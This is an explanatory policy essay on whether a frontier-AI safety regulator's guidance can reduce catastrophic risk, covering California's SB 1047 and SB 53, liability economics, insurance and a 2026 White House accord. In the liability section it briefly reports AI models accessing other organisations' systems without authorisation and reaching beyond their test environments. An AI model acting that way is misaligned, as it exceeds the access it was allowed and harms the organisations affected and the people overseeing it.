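# Can a frontier-AI safety regulator issue guidance that reduces catastrophic risk?

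## The proposed agency and the dispute over its guidance

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large damage. To reduce this risk, a government can make companies pay for harm after it happens, or it can set up an expert agency that tells developers which precautions to take. An agency's advice may be bad, and people who agree about the danger from AI disagree about how much the possibility of bad advice should count against having an agency.

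In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). As introduced, the bill would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, whose duties included writing safety guidance for developers. The Legislature removed the division from the final version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Because the division never existed, its critics and defenders could only predict how good its guidance would be.

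The bill applied only to very large models. By the summer of 2024, it covered a new model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth as many operations. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, if those crimes caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

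### Guidance, rules, standards and company frameworks

Guidance is an official statement of what developers should do to be safe, whether or not the law requires them to follow it. In everyday use, people also apply the word loosely to binding rules, technical standards and companies' own safety plans. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024 included all of these, so it is a useful example for distinguishing them.

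A binding rule creates a duty, and breaking it is a violation in itself. The bill required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, to issue regulations on how outside auditors must inspect developers, and it set a civil penalty for auditors who recklessly broke them. The agency also had to publish guidance on preventing critical harms, but developers only had to "consider" it. A company that considered the guidance and chose another precaution would have met that duty, although it might still have had to defend its choice under the bill's general requirement of reasonable care.

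Standards bodies specify how to do or measure something, but their technical standards have no legal force until a law or contract refers to them. SB 1047 referred to such standards by requiring developers to consider applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from other reputable standard-setting organisations. It also required the state's own guidance to be consistent with NIST's.

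A safety framework is a plan that a developer writes, and can change, for testing its models and limiting severe risks. SB 1047 called this a "safety and security protocol" and would have required every covered developer to adopt one, follow it and publish a redacted copy. Several developers already had such plans, including Anthropic, which calls its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Guidance has more influence when ignoring it can have legal consequences. Pre-harm enforcement means penalties or orders for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. If a state can sue a developer for weak precautions, and the court looks to the agency's guidance to decide what counts as weak, a developer that ignores the guidance risks a penalty or order even though the guidance is formally voluntary. Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned this combination of voluntary guidance and legal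 penalties.

### What the division would have done

In the March 2024 draft, the division was part of California's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the draft required the division to issue guidance, standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities, accredit outside auditors, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The division was also to run confidential forums where developers could compare their methods of managing risk without breaching antitrust law.

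The forums had gone by July, but the list had otherwise grown. In the July draft the California Legislature moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and gave it these tasks, among others:

- to review the compliance certificates that developers would file each year and publish a summary of the findings;
- to issue guidance on preventing critical harms, including "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' statutory duties;
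- to issue separate guidance on how to conduct an audit;
- to publish anonymised reports of safety incidents;
- to describe which AI events would probably amount to a state of emergency;
- to propose model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act;
- to update, every year from 2027, the computing thresholds that decided which models the law covered.

Fees on developers would have funded the division, which would have reviewed its guidance every 24 months. The dispute is over this guidance. Developers would have had to protect their models against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down promptly, and adopt a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The statute did not specify which tests would give such assurance or what level of security was appropriate, and the division's guidance was supposed to fill in the detail. The division would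 also have had influence through its proposed jury instructions, which were to cover how a jury should compare one developer's protocol with those of its peers. The Judicial Council, which sets the state's model instructions, could have declined to adopt them.

### From a duty to implement to a duty to consider

The legal force of the guidance changed a good deal between drafts, so arguments about the bill are hard to follow without knowing which draft they refer to.

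The March draft defined "covered guidance" broadly to include applicable guidance from NIST and the division, the practices of other developers, best practices that experts in universities and non-profit organisations generally recognised, and the standards of standard-setting bodies. Before training a model, a developer had to judge whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and it had to incorporate all applicable covered guidance in that judgement. If the developer could exclude the possibility, most of the bill's further duties did not apply. If it could not, it had to implement all covered guidance before training began.

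In April the California Legislature narrowed the definition of covered guidance to guidance from NIST and the division, together with the practices of comparable developers, and made the initial judgement optional. Developers still had to "implement all covered guidance" for any model without the exemption, so the division's guidance was close to a binding rule for those models. At this stage, a developer's own protocol also had to meet any further criteria that the division set out in guidance.

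In June, the Assembly committee abolished the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The same amendments removed the term "covered guidance" and the duty to implement it, and replaced them with a single sentence saying that developers "shall consider applicable guidance" from the division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The committee's commentary gave no separate reason for this change. It did explain that the committee had put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above the division because the division was gaining power over auditors and over the scope of the law, and the committee wanted the division's work to be "fair and free of bias".

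The penalties did not soften as quickly. The July draft made it unlawful for developers to breach any of their duties, including the duty to consider guidance. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a model shut down or deleted only after actual harm or in the face of an imminent threat, but the financial penalty required neither. Anthropic had this draft, in which the guidance was advisory, when it wrote to the Legislature in July.

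### The August amendments, the veto and SB 53

Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which gives the account of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders worried about excessive institutional overhead. They gave its three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency: the computing thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors. Civil penalties on developers now required actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law.

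The final text removed the division but kept the guidance requirement. It repeated the old description of the task almost word for word and set a faster timetable, with guidance due by January 2027 and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board had to approve any guidance before it took effect, and developers still had to consider the guidance.

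Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected to regulating models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that did not cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

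SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10^26 threshold, must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures its models and takes account of national and international standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) stressed in its analysis of the final bill that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, departs from it or makes misleading statements about it, and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The state can therefore act before any harm occurs, but it enforces what the company has promised and said, and does not judge whether the promised precautions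 are good enough.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Frontier Model Division. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of companies' internal risk assessments. It may also designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. Neither body is responsible for telling developers how to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said the requirements would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed.

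### Anthropic's case against the division

Anthropic (2024) set out its objection to the division in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company accepted much of the bill's premise. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not believe the private sector had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It offered to support the bill if the Legislature made a long list of changes, including eliminating the division.

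In a mature industry, a regulator can write down what competent firms already do. Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research", and it offered its own experience as evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining it, but staff found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The argument was that if the people closest to the technology could not yet write clear precautions for themselves, it was doubtful that anyone could write them for the whole industry.

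Anthropic also raised concerns about who would write the guidance. The new state bodies had what it called a "broad yet vague" mandate (the tasks, limits and powers that a law gives an agency) to define standards in a complex, fast-moving field with no established practices. They also had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Their wide discretion and inexperience made the outcome hard to predict. According to the letter, many stakeholders feared that the division's opinions or political agenda might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the large companies.

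From these premises, Anthropic concluded that there was a substantial risk that the bill and the agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes. Wrong guidance might be ineffective, burdensome, or both. Penalties made such errors more serious, because a developer could be sued over its precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic also compared safety frameworks to wet clay and warned that prescribing too much too early could fix poor practices in place for years, a danger usually called lock-in.

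In its letter, Anthropic correctly described the duty in the July draft as one to "consider" guidance that nobody had yet written. It objected that the state would define standards and then enforce them before any harm occurred. It proposed instead a deterrence model, in which developers choose their own precautions and answer for them in court if a catastrophe follows.

The August amendments met part of this request. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for (Anthropic, 2024). The company now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Removing the division and narrowing pre-harm enforcement accounted for much of the improvement.

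Anthropic was still concerned that the guidance might be enforced indirectly, through audits. The Government Operations Agency would issue the non-binding guidance and also write the binding rules for audits, and auditors would have to measure developers against every requirement of the bill, including reasonable care. An auditor might therefore treat the guidance as the test of reasonable care. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but it found the language ambiguous. It also noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred.

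The August 2024 letter shows that Anthropic did not object to official guidance. It expected the federal AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, to develop non-binding guidance on national security risks with AI companies, and it suggested that California could use that guidance. It thought prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The company attributed the difficulty to the speed of the technology, which makes regulation urgent but leaves regulators with little settled knowledge to base it on. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on the same dilemma: early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

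### The reply, and what it leaves to establish

Defenders of the division granted that it might issue poor guidance, but denied that this was a good reason to do without the division. They made three main claims in reply.

Their first argument was that guidance adds to the precautions a developer would take anyway and displaces none of them. Nothing in SB 1047 stopped a company from doing more than the division recommended. On this view, a developer that believed in a safety test would be unlikely to drop it merely because the official list left it out. Whether companies behave this way is an empirical question.

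The next claim was that the quality of guidance depends mainly on whom the agency employs, so the possibility of bad guidance is a reason to work on recruitment. On this view, the state can try to fix poor hiring, and a critic who expects it has not shown that the agency should issue no guidance.

Finally, the defenders thought that guidance did not need a high chance of success to be worthwhile. They conceded that a badly run division could draw a company's attention and resources towards unproductive work, but they considered this drawback small compared with the benefit of useful guidance on a catastrophic risk. They thought the state would probably be better off even with a 20 to 40% chance of good guidance and useless guidance the rest of the time. They acknowledged that this was a guess, and they did not base it on an expected-value calculation. They also assumed that bad guidance would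 achieve nothing, and the balance would be less favourable if it could make matters worse.

The two sides were often talking about different stages of one process. A law gives the agency a mandate. The agency then has to find staff who understand frontier models, and the staff need information that only the developers have in order to write guidance. That guidance can raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe only if developers change what they do in response. Anthropic's doubts are mostly about the early stages, from the vague mandate to guidance that might be wrong. The additivity claim is about the developers' response, and the figure of 20 to 40% is an estimate of how often the whole process would lower the risk.

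## Leaving safety choices to developers and holding them liable

Whether official guidance lowers risk depends on what developers would do without it. A company with no regulator still has reasons to be careful, because it can lose customers and staff, and victims can sue it. Anthropic's deterrence model relies on lawsuits, and in 2024 it was the main proposed alternative to the Frontier Model Division.

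### How the deterrence model would work

Under the proposal in Anthropic's July letter, any company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety framework, but the company would decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company failed to publish or follow its framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

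The rest of the scheme would take effect after a catastrophe. A court would decide whether the developer had exercised reasonable care, based partly on the quality of its framework. The developer would share liability if its framework fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Suppose terrorists use a model to help them make a pathogen. The developer's framework required a test for this ability, but only with the model's trained refusals in place. The court hears that other developers also test without the refusals. A jury could find that the weaker test fell below best practice and allowed a dangerous model onto the market. If the terrorists had stolen the model before the developer tested it, the flaw in the test would not have contributed to the attack, so it would not count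 against the developer.

Anthropic defended shared liability by contrasting a model with a laptop. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. It expected best practices to emerge from companies' experiments with their frameworks.

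### Shavell's four conditions

Economists have long compared lawsuits with safety regulation. The standard analysis is by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In a working paper that became a journal article in 1984, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which works better:

- whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
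- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it;
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

He concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, contains the mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

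*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Suppose that the company is under strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. If the company has assets *y* and victims sue with probability *q*, it will minimise a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

If victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full, the damages it expects to pay equal the harm it expects to cause. The company then chooses the level of care that is best for society without anyone telling it what that level is. If either condition fails, it takes too little care.

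The regulator in this model cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Its best option is to require the level of care that suits the average risk, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. A company facing liability can choose its level of care using what it knows about its own products. This favours liability, since developers plainly know more about their own systems than a new state office would.

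But the advantage is smaller when companies resemble each other, because a uniform standard then does less damage, and the few companies that train frontier models use broadly similar methods. A regulator may also know things that a developer does not, such as classified intelligence about weapons programmes or the details of a competitor's accident. When Shavell extended his model to include a fact about the danger that only the regulator knows, he found that companies that underestimate the danger take even less care.

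Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, so underestimation is a serious problem for this model. A company that thinks a catastrophe is impossible expects no lawsuit, and even enormous damages would not change its behaviour. Anthropic thought that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk would like its proposal because they could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but the public would share that peril. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found reasons to expect overconfidence among frontier developers, many of which are young, venture-funded companies. It also described a race for market share, and too little safety research because competitors benefit from the results.

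Victims might not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source. An attacker who used several AI models might leave no record of which one mattered, and under Anthropic's proposal the victims would also have to connect the attack to a particular defect in a framework. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. Shavell (2008) explained in *Liability for Accidents* that if only half of all injurers face liability, doubling the damages restores the expected payment. The correction fails if the company cannot pay the larger sum.

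Visible incidents do lead to lawsuits. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI was facing a class action under California's computer fraud law. According to the same article, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. So the companies already have some reason to fear the courts, at least for harm that people can trace.

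**Running costs.** Courts spend money on a case only after harm occurs, while a regulator must be funded every year. Lawsuits are expensive, though. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more to administer for every dollar a victim receives. Liability is probably still cheaper to run for very rare disasters, but the saving is small compared with hundreds of billions of dollars in harm, so running costs should carry little weight for catastrophic risk.

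### When the harm is larger than the company

The deterrence model looks weakest on the condition that developers can pay for the harm they cause. A developer with $5 billion of assets can pay in full if its model does $1 billion of damage. If the damage is $400 billion, it can pay at most $5 billion, or one-eightieth, and the victims or the public bear the rest. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of an electric utility that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose.

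Suppose a safety measure would reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the measure is worth $10 million to society, and under strict liability it also saves the developer $10 million in expected damages. If the disaster would cause $400 billion in damage, the measure is worth $4 billion to society, but it saves the developer only $50 million if the developer can pay at most $5 billion. The developer would therefore not spend $80 million on the measure, although the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost.

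Anthropic's proposal would do better than this, because reasonable care is a negligence standard. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care owes nothing even if a disaster follows. The developer would buy the $80 million measure because it would avoid its entire expected payment of $100 million (2% of $5 billion). Shavell proved that insolvency weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, but it still weakens them. If the measure cost $200 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule, and society would lose a benefit worth twenty times that cost.

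The advantage of negligence also depends on the developer knowing what a court will accept. Suppose the developer thinks a court would have a 50% chance of finding it negligent after a disaster even if it had adopted the measure. The measure would then save it only $75 million in expected damages, so it would no longer pay $80 million for it. Such doubt seems likely when the framework's quality is only one factor in the court's decision and best practices are unsettled.

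Some frontier developers are far richer than the one in the example. A company with $100 billion of assets could pay a quarter of a $400 billion bill, and would have a much stronger incentive to be careful. But catastrophes can be larger too. If a court valued each death at $10 million, damages for the deaths alone in an attack that killed 100,000 people would come to $1 trillion. A developer's assets may also be worth much less after a catastrophe, since investors would probably sell its shares and customers might leave.

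In Shavell's model, regulation and liability usually work best together. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it. But when a company's assets are very small relative to the harm, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard. For frontier AI, this suggests leaving much of the $1 billion harm to the courts and relying mainly on regulation for the $400 billion one.

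That conclusion applies to a standard that companies must meet. Developers only had to consider SB 1047's guidance, so it would have had a weaker effect. Shavell also noted that the authority's ability to devise safety regulation limits its value. His analysis is a strong reason to doubt that liability is enough for the largest harms, but we cannot tell from it whether California's division would have known what to recommend.

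### Insurance, penalties and warnings

One reply is to require developers to carry insurance, since they would be unlikely to buy enough voluntarily. If the chance of a $400 billion disaster is 1%, a fair premium for full cover is $4 billion, while the uninsured developer expects to lose only $50 million. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take care, but only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Shavell showed that if they can, the premium falls as a company takes more care, so the company chooses the right amount. If they cannot, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care, whereas an uninsured one at least has its own assets at stake. An AI insurer would therefore have to judge safety frameworks well, which critics doubted the division could do. Shavell's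 later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), adds that financial requirements can also keep out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more hopeful. Insurers in other industries have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and funded research, although they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged box-checking. He proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. A few major developers would share a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and a developer could not meet the mandate just by setting up its own insurance subsidiary. A shared insurer could gather knowledge from every developer and would lose money if its judgement were poor, so the proposal handles the problem of expertise better than most.

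The size of the losses is harder to deal with. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could bear losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost impossible to insure. If the developer in the example bought $20 billion of cover, it and its insurer could together pay $25 billion, or one-sixteenth of the $400 billion. That is five times what the developer could pay alone, but the public would still bear most of the loss.

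The state could instead penalise the risk itself, as nuclear regulators do when they fine operators for unsafe practices that have not caused an accident. The developer can afford such a penalty, because it only needs to exceed the cost of the missing precaution. If inspectors always noticed the omission, a fine slightly above $200 million would be enough to make the developer buy the $200 million measure. The fine would have to exceed $400 million if they noticed it half the time. The July draft of SB 1047 was mild by this test, because it capped the first penalty at about $10 million for the cheapest covered models.

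Penalties for risk are the remedy that deals most directly with insolvency, but they depend on a competent regulator because someone must decide in advance which precautions are adequate. Anthropic did not trust the state to make that decision.

Defenders of liability can also hope that smaller disasters will come first. A developer that had paid for several $1 billion accidents would know the danger was real and might take enough care to avoid the $400 billion one. That hope is reasonable if AI systems become dangerous gradually. But if their abilities grow quickly, the first accident large enough to trigger Anthropic's liability rule might also be too large for the developer to pay for.

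Events in 2026 give some support to both views. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that new safety commitments on this kind of behaviour followed, so the companies responded to warnings even without a catastrophe. But the warnings concerned models that break into computer systems, and developers may have learned little from them about other risks, such as models that could help people make biological weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes more generally that lawsuits after the fact cannot prevent every harm and need to be combined with regulation.

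### Courts and the expertise problem

Under the deterrence model, a court rather than a state agency eventually has to say what good precautions are. It would have to compare a developer's framework with best practices that Anthropic itself described as still unsettled. Some defenders of the division thought courts would do this no better than an average version of the division. A company would probably find a court harder to influence than a regulator, but the division could at least have hired AI specialists, and judges and juries are very unlikely to include any.

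Critics of SB 1047 have made the same point about expertise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, classed the bill itself as a liability-first law and warned that under such laws judges and juries with "no particular expertise on the topic" would probably write the first substantive standards. He accepted that lawsuits are useful in AI governance, especially for deployment and use, but thought them ill-suited to frontier development.

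Courts have some advantages over regulators. A regulator has to anticipate every important way a model might cause harm, while a court examines one failure that has already happened. The court can order the company to produce documents and can hear expert witnesses from both sides. This should make it easier to decide whether a particular test was inadequate, though a jury that knows the outcome may think the danger was more obvious than it was. Courts also learn from repetition. They settled what careful driving means over a great many road accidents, and learning about AI catastrophes the same way would require an unacceptable number of them.

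Shavell describes research showing that companies take the wrong amount of care when they cannot predict how a court will judge it, and sometimes take too much to avoid being wrongly found negligent. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that unpredictable lawsuits also discourage new companies and innovation. They propose that a public authority gather information and set safety standards in advance, and that companies that comply face lower penalties or, in some situations, no liability. Anthropic had warned that the division might hurt start-ups, but if Schwartzstein and Shleifer are right, vague liability can hurt them too.

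Strict liability would remove most of the burden from the courts. A judge would need to establish only that the model caused the harm and how large the harm was, without assessing the quality of the framework. But insolvency weakens incentives most under strict liability. A negligence standard reduces this problem by rewarding companies that take due care, but only if courts can recognise due care.

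Courts therefore need a source of expertise. Anthropic's test refers to "best practices or relevant standards", which federal agencies, academic researchers or industry-funded standards bodies might supply. The July draft of SB 1047 would have helped courts more directly by having the division propose jury instructions. Removing the division spared developers any mistakes it might have made, but courts lost a possible source of help.

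### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has since left most safety choices to developers without adding any liability. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino describes:

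- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
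- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

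Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it. Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to examine them. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, but it also wanted penalties for companies that misrepresented their safety plans, and liability for those whose poor plans contributed to a catastrophe. The accord has neither, though existing law still applies. A company that wrote the accord's commitments into its published framework under SB 53 could face a civil penalty in California for departing from them.

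The accord originally had no timetable, but the companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

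The agreement on dates is a first step towards implementation, but it came four weeks before the earliest deadline, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will comply. Even if they do, that would be limited evidence of safety, because the companies themselves set the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before an auditor had found any weaknesses or persuaded it to delay a dangerous model.

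## What the law asks of the regulator and who controls it

The White House accord gives no official the job of deciding whether a company's precautions are good enough. A statute could create that job, and its wording would shape the regulator's guidance even before the agency hired anyone. Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division partly because it thought the division's mandate was too broad and too vague.

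### Four choices in a mandate

Legislators have to choose which harms the agency should prevent. SB 1047 covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so the division would have had good reason to write about testing models for bioweapons skills, but little reason to cover biased hiring software. A short list of harms keeps the agency's work focused, but it may leave out a danger that nobody foresaw. The bill's drafters allowed for this by adding other grave harms "of comparable severity", and critics worried about how broadly an official could interpret that phrase.

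The law may give a regulator other aims that compete with safety. Suppose a thorough test of a model's cyberattack skills takes six weeks. An agency whose only aim is safety would probably recommend all six. If the agency must also help American companies stay ahead of foreign rivals, it might recommend two, and its staff could do so in good faith because their mandate includes both aims. Developers would then read that two weeks of testing is safe practice, although the agency's own experts thought otherwise. A legislature can reduce this problem by ranking the aims, or by making the agency publish its safety findings separately from its recommendations.

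The law also determines how much the agency's staff may decide for themselves. SB 53 leaves them almost no decisions about precautions, while SB 1047 left most of the detail to the division. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the research organisation GovAI, considers supervision, in which staff can demand information from companies and have wide discretion over what to do with it. According to the article, governments should use supervision only if no other approach would achieve their objective, the objective matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets this test. Anthropic's objection in 2024 was mainly about the last condition, because the company doubted that a new state agency could identify the right precautions.

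The law also has to settle who appoints the agency's head and who can dismiss or overrule them. If one politician can do all three, the rest of the mandate may matter much less, because a head who publishes an unwelcome finding can lose the job the next day. A legislature can give the head a fixed term, or require a board to approve guidance, as the final version of SB 1047 did. But these protections also make it harder to remove an incompetent head, so people who fear bad guidance more than political interference may not want them to be strong.

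### Why critics expect the remit to grow

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that even a well-written mandate would not withstand political pressure. He made this argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* while California's legislators were still considering SB 1047. He assumed that over 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups can pressure regulators.

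He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division in a world where catastrophic risks had not materialised. The staff have little to do and want to prove their value. Parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The division has no authority over education, but it is the state's expert on the models the parents use and holds the developers' safety certificates. It could decide that a developer had not really given "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the state might then demand the company's records or sue. Grateful legislators might give the division more staff and wider powers the following year.

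Ball pointed out that the draft at the time would have made this easier. The division could change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The $100 million minimum did not apply to them, so the division could have extended its reach to small, specialised products for schools or law firms.

Ball's argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to act dishonestly. But Ball supported it with a hypothetical case rather than the history of a real agency, so it shows how a regulator's remit could expand but not how often that happens.

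Defenders of SB 1047 replied that its purpose was narrow enough to prevent this. If a governor wanted to punish a company because its model had produced a fake political image, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the image had caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably severe. Critics had less confidence in California's courts, but the defenders seem to have the better case on penalties, because the bill's catch-all phrase for other harms refers back to a list of extreme ones.

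Their case is weaker for guidance. The division could have advised developers to filter out political misinformation, and developers would only have had to consider the advice. A company might have followed it to avoid trouble, and no court would have had reason to decide whether the advice was within the division's remit. A narrow purpose limits voluntary guidance only if somebody checks the guidance against it. The Board of Frontier Models could have made that check under the final bill. A legislature could also require the agency to state which of the listed harms each recommendation is meant to prevent.

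Other changes would address Ball's point about thresholds. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can recommend updates to the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can make them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A small company that adapts a model for schools would then be outside the law, whatever computing thresholds the agency set.

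One reader of Ball's essay thought that having no agency might be worse, because after an AI scandal politicians would have to pass a new law in a hurry, and it might be broader than anything in SB 1047. Ball thought the concern was reasonable but preferred cheaper ways of preparing than a permanent agency. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, relied on transparency and the common law, and proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

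AI companies may also pressure the agency to do as little as possible. These pressures might not cancel out. The agency might become strict about AI in schools, because the teachers' unions care about it, and lenient about bioweapons tests, because the developers are the only organised group that follows the subject closely. That would be particularly bad for reducing catastrophic risk.

### When a broad scope is worth having

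People's views on the regulator's scope depend heavily on how good they expect the regulator to be. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a federal agency with power to approve models. In an earlier debate over the group, some supporters saw little harm in its very broad definition of frontier AI because they expected the agency to approve safe models quickly.

Suppose developers plan to release 100 models in a year and five of them are dangerous. A narrow law covers the 20 largest models, including four of the dangerous ones, while a broad law covers all 100. The broad law adds 80 models to the agency's work, 79 of which are safe.

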